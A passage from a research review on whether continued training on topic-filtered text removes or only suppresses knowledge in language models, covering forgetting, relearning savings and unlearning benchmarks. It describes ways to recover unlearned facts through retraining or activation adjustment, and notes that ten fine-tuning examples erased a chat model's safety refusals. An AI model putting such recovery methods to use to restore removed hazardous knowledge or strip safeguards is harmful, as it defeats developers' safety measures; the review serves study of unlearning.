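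Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, prove a general version of this for linear regression with more features than training examples. In that setting many different sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts. Training from scratch finds the smallest weights that fit the retain data. Fine-tuning finds the fitting weights closest to the original model's. They write the fine-tuned weights as

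w_tuned = (I − P) w_original + P w_retain

Here w_retain fits the retain data, P picks out the part of the weights that the fine-tuning examples can affect, and I − P picks out the rest. In the two-weight example, P keeps the first weight and I − P keeps the second. Fine-tuning replaces the part P picks out with the same part of w_retain and leaves the rest unchanged. Since the original model already fit all the data, the fine-tuned model is identical to it, and its loss on the forget data remains zero.

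Ding and colleagues prove this first for forget and retain data with no features in common, then for data that share some features. The overlap doesn't affect the fine-tuned model, but it does change what the retrained model gets right. They saw the same pattern in an image classifier that was supposed to forget one class of pictures. It misclassified all the pictures in that class after retraining from scratch, but only 8.36% of them after fine-tuning on the other classes. *SIFU* (2022) had earlier given a linear-regression example in which no amount of fine-tuning produces the retrained model.

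Unlike the models in this setting, language models never fit their training data exactly, and training changes their features. The theorem's prediction of zero forgetting is therefore too strong for them. But the theorem does explain why a longer continuation need not help. If nothing in the retain data would change some piece of knowledge, training on more of the same data won't change it either.

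Weight decay is one thing that could gradually erase such knowledge. Most developers train with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight is useful for the training data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000. After 10,000 steps, the second weight in the example would have fallen from 3 to about 2.7, and the model would answer about 4.7 instead of 5. The effect seems small over short runs. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) turned weight decay off while training a model with half a billion parameters on 40 million tokens, and the model forgot about as much as it did with weight decay on.

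Even a little text about the topic can counteract this wear. Suppose the retain data also includes a passing mention of virology, with the input (1, 0.1) and the right answer 2.3. Once the second weight falls below 3, the model gets this example slightly wrong, and training pushes the weight back up. Filtered web text contains many such mentions. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist lets through documents that contain only one of its terms. These mentions matter little at the start of a continuation. If they make up a share s of the filtered corpus, the ratio from the first derivation becomes (p − s) / (1 − p), which barely differs from the original ratio when s is much smaller than p. They matter more later, because training on them keeps reinforcing what the model knows about the topic.

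### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge abruptly when it learns something new. It seems to imply that a topic left out of training will soon disappear. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made the problem well known. They taught a small network the 17 sums of single digits that include a one, such as 1 + 4, until it got all of them right. Then they taught it the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five rounds, its score on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

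The new sums required many of the same weights to produce different answers. The network had learned to answer 5 for 1 + 4, and now it had to answer 6 for 2 + 4, where only the first digit had changed. McCloskey and Cohen found the same abrupt forgetting in a second experiment, modeled on memory tests with people, where each cue stayed the same but its answer changed. People in the original tests forgot the old answers much more gradually.

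In the two-weight model, catastrophic forgetting requires a new example that contradicts an old one. If the input (1, 0) must now give −1 instead of 2, training lowers the first weight to −1, and the output for the forget example falls from 5 to 2. The filtered text contains no such examples, because its web pages resemble those the model has already trained on and their correct next tokens haven't changed.

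*Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a workshop, reports that forgetting is worst when old and new items share much of their internal representation and the network makes large errors on the new ones. Filtered web text shares a great deal with the forget domain, but the model makes few large errors on it that training could correct. The summary also describes experiments by Hetherington in which first training a network on many items of the same kind almost eliminated the interference. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found a similar effect of prior training in language models. Models that started from random weights kept losing facts as they learned others, while pretrained models gradually accumulated them. In the pretrained models, a new fact weakened an old one mainly when the two were closely related.

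A model can partly retain a fact even after training on other facts that compete directly with it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another, then examined the facts it could no longer state in answer to any test question. For facts taught by repeating a statement, the model kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability that the original training had produced. It usually answered with the most recently taught fact instead, so it had learned to give a different answer without losing all of the earlier information.

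A model forgets some of what it stops seeing, even if the new text doesn't contradict it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked facts inserted into pretraining and found that the model forgot them along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. Forgetting was faster with smaller batches, which is consistent with noisy gradients being part of the cause. The rate for inserted facts probably overstates how fast a topic such as virology would fade, because virology appears throughout pretraining and draws on much other biology, while the model had little chance to connect the inserted facts with anything else.

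### Which weights do the forgetting

Han and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for forgetting by holding one group at a time at its original values during continued pretraining. If the model then forgot less, changes to that group must have contributed. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean, with no replay, and measured how much the loss rose on English and code.

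A large part of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the weights a model uses to score each token in its vocabulary as a possible next word. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and the models still learned Korean just as well. The sixth model was unstable at its chosen learning rate. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

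The cause lies in how a model learns which token comes next. At every position, training raises the score of the right token and lowers the scores of all the others. For token t, the gradient on its output embedding is

(p_t − 1) h if t is the right token, and p_t h if it isn't

where p_t is the probability the model gave to t and h is its internal summary of the preceding text. A token that never appears in the new corpus is never the right one, so every update pushes its score down. Each push is tiny, but AdamW scales its steps by the usual size of a weight's gradient. A weight whose gradient is always small and always has the same sign therefore moves almost as far as one with a large gradient.

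This resembles suppression, since words become less likely while the rest of the network could still contain the relevant facts, but it isn't easy to reverse. When Han and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the drift from the output embeddings after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. The embeddings had also changed during training in ways that partly offset the drift, and subtracting the drift left those changes with nothing to offset.

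Forgetting also happens outside the output embeddings. In the same five models, freezing the weights with the largest gradients in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings, removed 26–57% of the forgetting, but it also reduced how much Korean the models learned by 1–41%. Protecting the output embeddings hardly reduces how much the models learn.

### Would a topic filter starve the vocabulary?

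How much this matters for filtering depends on whether removing a topic makes its words rare. Han and colleagues compared three new corpora for a 410-million-parameter model. They define a corpus's vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in the old text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the 40 million new tokens. They measure forgetting as the rise in cross-entropy loss on the old text.

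| New corpus | Vocabulary deficiency | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 |
| Computer code | 55.9% | 0.080 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 |

A rise of 0.657 roughly halves the probability the model typically gives the right token, while a rise of 0.043 lowers it by about 4%. The order was the same in two other models. A higher learning rate inflates the Korean figure, and Han and colleagues say it roughly quadrupled the forgetting in this model. Dividing the figure by four gives about 0.16, which is still twice the figure for code.

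A corpus with one topic removed would probably have low deficiency, though Han and colleagues did not test one. The threshold of 1,000 in 40 million is one token in 40,000. English web text without virology still contains words like "virus" and "cell", and tokenizers typically split rare technical terms into pieces that also occur in other words. Anyone planning to continue training on filtered text could check this beforehand by counting how often the tokens in forget-domain text appear in the filtered corpus.

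The closest comparison in their experiments is Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers whose vocabulary the models already knew well. Holding all the output embeddings fixed during training on Alpaca removed at most 2.7% of the forgetting in the two models that keep separate input and output embeddings. Holding fixed the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, removed 28% and 40%. With familiar vocabulary, most of the forgetting instead came from changes to the body of the network, where old and new knowledge share weights.

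A token-level filter, like the one tested on medical text, could instead make the removal fraction misleadingly high. Words that occur only in medicine would never be the correct next token during the continuation, and training on the remaining tokens would lower their scores. The loss on medical text could then rise quickly even if the model lost little medical knowledge.

### Spare capacity and model size

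A model could also lose a topic because it needs the capacity to learn something else. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this by pretraining models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish for different lengths of time, then training them further on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated, which stood in for the original training data. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, and could learn more Spanish only by losing some English.

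This fits the earlier derivation. A model with enough spare capacity can fit the forget and retain text equally well, so both gradients are close to zero at the minimum and training on one kind of text has little effect on the other. A model without spare capacity has to trade one off against the other, so g_f is larger and the model forgets faster when one kind of text is removed from training.

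Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2–4 bits per parameter. That would be about 1.7–3.4 gigabytes for O'Brien and colleagues' models, which trained on only about 80 tokens per parameter. These models are much closer to the model with spare capacity, so they could learn from new web text without needing to overwrite much of their virology knowledge. Filtered continuation may work better on some small commercial models, which train on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Forgetting also depends on the learning rate and on replay, which reduced forgetting more than a larger model did in Marek and colleagues' experiments.

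Han and colleagues' Korean experiments give only limited evidence that larger models forget less. Forgetting fell from 0.66 at 410 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion, but every model received 40 million tokens, so the larger ones had far less new text per parameter. When Han and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model for longer, at a lower learning rate, its forgetting rose from 0.044 at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 160 million.

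Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied much larger corpora in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which Alibaba's Qwen team made from them by continued pretraining, mainly on code. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before this training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. This count shows losses that an average score hides, because newly correct answers can cancel out newly wrong ones. The last column divides the share of questions forgotten by the share the model knew before the training.

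| Parameters | Known before | Forgotten | Forgotten as a share of known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 6.8% | 13% |
| 7 billion | 60.4% | 7.6% | 13% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% | 8.0% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 74.6% | 6.4% | 9% |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. This is true of the share of prior knowledge forgotten, which falls fairly steadily with size, but the raw amount forgotten rises up to 14 billion parameters. The type of new text affected forgetting more than model size did. A 7-billion-parameter model that continued training on mathematics forgot a raw amount of 12.9%, which was about a fifth of what it had known.

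Training on code is a more drastic change than removing one topic from web text, yet the Coder models lost only 8–10% of their knowledge of science and technology, a category that includes virology and medicine. No control model continued training on general text, so part of this loss may come from further training of any kind. Scoring errors may also account for some of it. When the researchers used ordinary chat prompts instead of prompts with worked examples, forgetting looked much worse, largely because the Coder models tended to add code to their replies and the scoring program couldn't find the answer.

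## How fast does knowledge lost through disuse come back?

Relearning savings, which can reveal suppressed knowledge in a language model, began as a measure of human memory in the nineteenth century.

### Ebbinghaus's savings

In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by how long he took to relearn material, which could reveal half-remembered items that a recitation test would have missed. Using himself as the only subject, he read rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned them again. His savings were the share of the original learning time that he no longer needed. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives them as 58% after about 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself and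 got a similar curve, except that his savings after 31 days were only 4%.

For a language model, tokens can stand in for time:

S = 1 − (tokens to relearn) / (tokens to learn the first time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model first needed 50 million tokens of virology text to reach a certain score. If it lost the ability during filtered training and then needed 2 million tokens to reach that score again, the relearning savings S would be 1 − 2/50, or 96%.

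This doesn't necessarily mean that 96% of the knowledge survived. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, work out when it would. Let memory strength grow by ν (nu) per unit of learning time, so that learning for a time L builds a strength of νL. If a share f of this survives, relearning for a time L′ has to make up the difference:

νL = f νL + νL′, which gives (L − L′) / L = f

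Savings then equal the surviving share, however strong the memory was at first. The proof assumes that strength grows at a constant rate, but language models tend to learn quickly at first and slowly later, so S depends on the score at which the test stops. For Marosi and Antal's Rust model, S would be 98% if the test stopped when the model had closed half the gap to an unfiltered model, and 87% if it stopped at nine tenths.

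A bigger problem is that a high S does not prove that a model remembers anything. Eleven of the same team's twelve smaller models would have savings of 92–98% on topics they had never been taught, because their general training had made those topics easier to learn.

People also get better at learning nonsense syllables with practice, which Murre and Chessa list among the reasons that psychologists gave up the savings method. Dros learned 33 practice lists before his first real one to limit this effect. The equivalent for a language model is a comparison with a never-taught model that has had just as much general training:

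net savings = 1 − (tokens for the filtered continuation to relearn) / (tokens for the never-taught model to learn)

If the never-taught model in the invented example needs 40 million tokens, the net savings are 95%. If it needs 2.5 million, they are only 20%, although S is 96% in both cases.

### Why relearning some facts revives others

Retraining can also bring back facts that aren't in the retraining set. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a small network on 100 pairs of random ten-bit strings, to produce the second string in each pair from the first. After 1,300 passes, it had learned every pair. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 passes, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. In the early passes of retraining, the other 50 improved almost as much as the 50 in the retraining set. The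 result was similar when they retrained on only ten of the original pairs.

Their explanation relies on the network storing the pairs in many of the same weights. A network with two weights can be drawn as a point on a graph, with one weight on each axis. The combinations of weights that give the right answer for one pair form a straight line, and a network that knows two pairs sits where their lines cross. New learning moves the point away in a random direction. Retraining on one pair moves it straight towards that pair's line, and from most starting positions this also brings it closer to the other line. The benefit shrinks as the point nears the first line, because there is less error left to correct.

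The size of the effect depends on how much the facts' inputs overlap. Hinton and Plaut calculated that, in a network without hidden units, a little retraining on one pair improves another pair by an average of 0.25 times as much as direct retraining would. Retraining on 50 pairs gives each of the other pairs 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of improvement. Each retrained pair gets 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25 units, so the others improve 94% as fast. With ten retrained pairs, the same formula gives 77%. These figures apply only at the very start of retraining.

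A network could also improve on the other facts because the retraining set contains clues to them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call improvement "recovery" only when it depends on the original learning, and call the rest generalization. They found that networks with hidden units recovered old items even when there was no generalization. The amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their old values.

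Filtered continuation probably leaves a model open to this kind of recovery. Its weights should stay fairly close to the old solution, because little in the filtered text pushes them away from it, and facts about a topic share vocabulary and background knowledge. But recovery also depends on how the weights moved. *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) studies linear networks that partly forget a set of associations and then relearn some of them. Relearning helps the remaining associations if the weights drifted at random, but the paper proves that it makes them worse on average if all the weights shrank towards zero.

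AdamW's weight decay shrinks weights in this way. The effect is weak over a short continuation, but after a very long one, retraining on some facts might fail to revive others that the model still partly holds. Evidence from people is mixed too. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which people who relearned some of the letters on a scrambled keyboard also got better at the rest, but not every study has found this effect.

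### Spurious forgetting in language models

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The researchers pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

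To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout this training, retrained each one for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half, which covered different facts. Accuracy was nearly 100% for the checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% for the last one. They conclude that the model had mostly lost "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knew to the questions.

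They saw the same kind of rebound in a safety test of Llama 2 7B Chat, which its developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on ten examples lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%.

Old facts can even return without retraining on the old topic. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B. They gave each set its own half of the possible answers, so people in A, for example, came from different cities than people in B. Then they trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

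Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although A never reappeared in the training data, and then slowly declined. When the answers for the new people came from both halves, recall of both old sets declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing.

A simplified model explains the collapse. All questions about home towns produce similar internal states in the network, so training on new people shifts the states for old people as well. If α (alpha) is the strength of the component that all the states share, then

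rate of change of an old fact's state ≈ −α × (average error gradient on the new facts)

The right side is the same for every old fact, so all the states shift by the same amount. If the new answers are all in B's half, the shift favors answers in that half over A's. The differences between A facts remain, and the model needs those differences to tell the facts apart.

Recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shift shared across facts shrinks the part of the state that is specific to each fact. This does no harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong, but once it has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them and further training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared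 and only the slow erosion remained.

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion parameters, and tracked its recall of real facts that it had initially got right. Recall collapsed and then recovered when the new training text was about invented people with random attributes. It did not recover when the text was about real products and their manufacturers, whose names the model could partly predict from the kind of product. In that case, removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, so most of them were still in the weights. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of text also differed in other ways.

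A filtered continuation probably causes little of this collapse, because ordinary web text has answers of every kind and so is more like the run in which the new answers came from both halves. The model would then mostly lose individual facts slowly, which is the kind of loss Palit and colleagues consider lasting. They didn't test how quickly direct retraining could restore those facts, so the 96% recovery found by Zheng and colleagues may overestimate how much knowledge lost through disuse would come back. Rewarming the learning rate could still cause some temporary loss, since higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

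### Testing facts left out of the retraining

Zheng and colleagues could tell memory from new learning because their test questions covered facts missing from the retraining set. A model that is retrained on a virology textbook and then answers questions from it may have learned the answers from the book. If it instead trains on half of the facts and improves on the other half, the improvement probably comes from its earlier training, as long as the retraining facts give no clues to the test facts.

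Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turned this idea into a general test. They define removal strictly. Let θ (theta) be the model's original weights, Y the answer to a question, and U the process that is supposed to remove it. Removal is complete if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

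A fact has been fully removed from a model if the model's weights would be the same had the fact been different, apart from chance differences in training. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model with this fact fully removed would have the same weights if the year had been 1949. A model that was never taught a fact meets this standard unless the fact can be inferred from the rest of its corpus. A model that learned the fact and then continued training on filtered text starts that training from weights that depend on the fact, so it could meet the standard only if the training erased every trace.

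The test splits the facts to be removed into two sets that share as little information as possible. An attacker trains the model on the first set and measures its accuracy on the second. Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained each unlearned model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

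This ratio includes points from guessing. If a hypothetical original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model guessing at random would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 42%. Even so, a rate of 88% means most of the facts were still there.

For one dataset, which consisted of random birthdays for invented people, Deeb and Roger also tested a model that had never been taught the facts. Knowing one birthday is no help with another, and after training on T this model reached at most 31.2% on V, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Other models learned the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, and under two of the three unlearning methods their recovery rates were below 35%. Their accuracy on V was therefore also below 35%, since the original model can't score above 100%. This means they did little or no better after retraining than the never-taught model. Under the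 third method, RMU, most of the birthdays came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are stored more superficially than pretrained ones and are easier to remove, so a filtered continuation tested on recently fine-tuned facts could look more effective than it is.

Another way to rule out new learning is to recover the knowledge without retraining. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) recovered 50–90% of unlearned facts by adjusting internal activity while the models answered.

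Low accuracy on V is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger expect that if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on T could leave the facts in V hidden. This is a bigger problem for filtered continuation than for the methods they tested. An unlearning method acts on all the unwanted facts at once, and retraining on some of them can often undo its effect on the rest. Disuse may weaken each fact separately, in which case retraining on T would barely raise accuracy on V even if the model still held traces of those facts. A better test would then be to retrain on V as well and compare how fast the model learns it with how fast a never-taught model does. Retraining on T and testing on V also requires facts that are independent of each other, so this method can't easily measure a skill such as programming.

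### How large is the gap?

Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline. A matched never-taught model would supply one.

The filtered continuation and the never-taught model should train on the same forget-domain text with the same settings, and be given the same tests during training. A filtered continuation that still answers most virology questions will reach the target early, but its first test will already have shown that knowledge. Net savings are therefore more informative about suppressed knowledge when the two models start with similar scores. They should also be measured at several learning rates, since a method that only slows down fine-tuning can look like it removed the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried one such method, RepNoise, and recovered the knowledge after a wider search over training settings.

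By this measure, Marosi and Antal's chess models had net savings of 80–95% when they relearned lost skills. This is a clear sign of memory, but the networks were small and trained on a narrow task. The language-model experiments don't provide an equivalent figure for filtered continuation, because Zheng et al. and Palit et al. made their models forget by teaching them new facts, and Deeb and Roger used dedicated unlearning methods.

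O'Brien and colleagues have already done half of the comparison for biology. Their never-taught models still resisted learning the missing material after training on 305 million tokens of it. If a model that had continued training on filtered text started with a similarly low score but caught up with an unfiltered model after 3 million tokens, the net savings would be more than 99%, and continued training would have suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it.

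The gap would be much harder to see for topics that never-taught models pick up quickly, such as Rust or viral proteins. Murre and Dros similarly warn that savings can't measure how much people forget of material they can learn in one reading. A small gap on such a topic wouldn't mean that the filtered continuation was safe to publish, because anyone with the right data could quickly teach the topic to either model.

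## What happens in unlearning benchmarks when a model is trained only on the data to be kept?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a model that has already trained on it. One of the simplest methods is to train the model further on only the data to be kept, which is a small-scale version of continued training on filtered data. Image classifiers trained this way still recognized 16% to 100% of the pictures they were supposed to forget. The two main benchmarks for language models do not include this method. In the closest published equivalent, the model lost much of the exact wording. On a test of whether its answers still matched the facts, however, it closed at most 58% of the gap to a model that had never seen the data.

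### The retrained model as the standard

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a company may also have to remove the data from any model it trained on them. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (He, Sarwar and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the deleted data (the forget set). Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to get close to that result with less compute. The retrained model is the standard for both approaches, just as a model never trained on the filtered-out text is the standard for approximations of filtering.

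*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes matching a model retrained without the unwanted data from removing a concept, which only requires that the model no longer produce anything about it. A model that refuses every question about virology might count as having lost the concept, but it wouldn't match a retrained model, which would try to answer and often get it wrong.

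Developers can make exact unlearning cheaper by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that they only have to retrain the models whose shards contained deleted examples. This works for a few deletions. If the deleted examples fall at random across P shards, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, calculate that n deletions affect an average of

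P · [1 − (1 − 1/P)ⁿ]

shards. With 100 shards and 500 deletions, that is 99.3. A topic filter removes millions of documents, so it would affect every shard.

Training on the retain data alone became a common baseline because it is easy to run. Goel and colleagues point out that it can be used with any neural network and with large forget sets, and that it doesn't use the forget set. Researchers also had reason to think it might work, since neural networks are known for catastrophic forgetting.

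### Image classifiers

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried the baseline on a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10 (pictures of ten kinds of object) and a set of photographs of ten celebrities. They removed either a whole class or 100 pictures from one class, then trained the network further on the rest at a slightly higher learning rate. The table shows the share of the removed pictures that each network labeled correctly, averaged over three runs.

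| Removed pictures | Original network | After training on the rest | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One celebrity | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One kind of object | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 100 pictures of one celebrity | 100% | 100% | 84.7% |
| 100 pictures of one kind of object | 100% | 100% | 80.7% |

The retrained network recognizes most of the 100 pictures because it has seen others of the same person or object. Further training closed none of the remaining gap. When a whole class was removed, further training closed a tenth of the gap for objects, close to the 8.36% that Ding and colleagues later found, and none of it for faces. The original networks already labeled every training picture correctly, so further training on the retain data had almost nothing to correct.

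Goel and colleagues got much more forgetting when they froze the early layers of a network and trained only the last k layers on the retain data. In CF-k (for "catastrophic forgetting"), those layers start from their existing weights. In EU-k (for "exact unlearning"), they start again from random weights. In their experiment, they removed one class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. Later papers, including *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024), have adopted both methods as baselines.

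| Method | Removed pictures still given the old label | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.0% | – |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 4.4 s |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 5.2 s |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 9.4 s |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 10.8 s |
| Full retraining | 0% | 12.3 s |

CF-1 is a clear case of suppression. It changes only the output layer, so every feature that the earlier layers use to distinguish the removed class remains, but the network no longer assigns the old label to four fifths of the pictures. The removed class is never the right answer in the retain data, so training keeps lowering its score, as Han and colleagues found with the output embeddings of language models.

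EU-k resets the last k layers completely and freezes the rest, so any memory that remains must come from the frozen layers. After EU-1, the new output layer was never trained on the old label as a correct answer, yet the network still assigns that label to 9.6% of the removed pictures. The frozen layers probably still respond to those pictures in a distinctive way, and the new random weights sometimes favor the old label. Resetting ten layers nearly eliminates these predictions. The 13.6-point difference between CF-10 and EU-10 measures the memory that further training failed to erase from the last ten layers.

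These results are less encouraging for filtered continuation than they look, for two reasons. First, CF-k used half as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training. For O'Brien and colleagues' language models, half of the original training would be 275 billion tokens, which would save little compared with retraining from scratch. Second, the drop in the output layer depends on the removed label being completely absent from the training data. A topic filter leaves most of the topic's words in the corpus, where they are still often the right next token.

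Removing a class is also an easy test to pass. Goel and colleagues built a harder one by swapping the labels on 2,000 pictures of cats and 2,000 of dogs before training a 110-layer network. They used the mislabeled pictures as the forget set and measured how often the network still confused the two animals after unlearning. Much of the confusion remained when they reset only the last layer, and it faded gradually as they retrained more layers. The class-removal test had not detected these traces of the forgotten data in the early layers.

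On this harder test, CF-k caused roughly as much forgetting as EU-k at the same depth, in half the time. But the retain data included correctly labeled cats and dogs, which contradicted the swapped labels, so further training could correct the model's mistakes. Filtered web text, by contrast, rarely contradicts what a model knows about virology.

### TOFU and its missing baseline

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still used it in October 2026. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs. This raised the overlap between Llama 2 7B's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on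 a scale from 0 to 1. The task is then to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

The reference is a model fine-tuned on only the other authors. For each question about the forgotten authors, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

The benchmark adjusts each probability for the length of the answer. A model that has learned about the author has a low truth ratio, because it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference model. The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of this test. A value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable.

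Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, all of which use the forget set, but did not test training on the retain set alone. Their rules would also keep such training short, because they require the compute for unlearning to grow in proportion to the size of the forget set. To forget 20 authors, a method may use at most 400 of the 3,600 retained question-answer pairs in each epoch. Five epochs in batches of 32 come to about 63 steps, and the model already answers the retained questions almost perfectly, so it would probably forget very little.

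The methods that use the forget set have improved. In 2024, none of the four reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even after ten epochs. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (April 2026) reports that most methods reached that threshold at the same size. Only two methods produced meaningful forgetting when models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had to forget 20 authors.

Part of the difference between the sizes is statistical. With n questions per model, the test detects a difference at the 5% level when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n). This threshold is 0.30 for two authors (n = 40) and 0.10 for 20 authors (n = 400). A model whose distribution differs from the reference by 0.2 would therefore pass with two authors but fail with 20.

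A p-value is also a poor measure of a filtered continuation's progress, because it shrinks as the number of questions grows. The truth ratio itself is a better measure. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a truth ratio of 0.475 for a model trained on all the authors and 0.627 for the reference. Their general usefulness scores are almost equal, at 0.599 and 0.591. A retain-only run would close some share of the 0.152 gap in truth ratio, and that share would be a removal fraction once a control run was available.

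### MUSE and later benchmarks

*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses longer, real texts instead of material about invented authors. One half of the benchmark uses BBC news articles, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to keep. In the other half, the model has to forget the Harry Potter books and keep half a million tokens from a fan encyclopedia about them. One table in the paper gives the length of the books as 1.1 million tokens, and another gives it as 3.3 million.

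MUSE tests whether a model can continue passages from the forget set word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether an attacker can tell that it was trained on them. The attacker compares the model's loss on the forget set with its loss on similar text it has never seen. If the loss on the forget set is unusually low, the model has forgotten too little. If it is unusually high, the unlearning has gone too far and can itself be detected. This loss comparison would be useful for filtered continuation, since a model could fail every question about a topic and still have unusually low loss on the original documents.

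Results from Rezaei and colleagues indicate how large a gap unlearning has to close. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, OLMo 2 7B's continuations of the forgotten text had an overlap of 0.49 with the original, compared with 0.17 for the reference model. On questions about the retained text, OLMo scored 0.62 and the reference model scored 0.67. On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, OLMo's answers had an overlap of 0.71 with the correct answers, compared with 0.37 for the reference model.

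None of the eight methods that Shi and colleagues tested trains on the retain data alone. They use retain data only in an extra loss term that preserves general ability while another term makes the model unlearn the forget set. Later comparisons also omit training on retain data alone, including those by Rezaei and colleagues, by Jeung, Yoon and No (2025) in *SEPS*, and by Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. These benchmarks provide models and reference scores for testing continued training on filtered text, but they don't report results for it.

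### Twenty million tokens of web text

A side experiment by Rezaei and colleagues comes closest to that result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all the TOFU authors, then trained it on about 20 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. They trained a reference model on only the retained authors, then on the same web text. The web text contained nothing about the authors to be forgotten, so the first model had continued training on filtered text.

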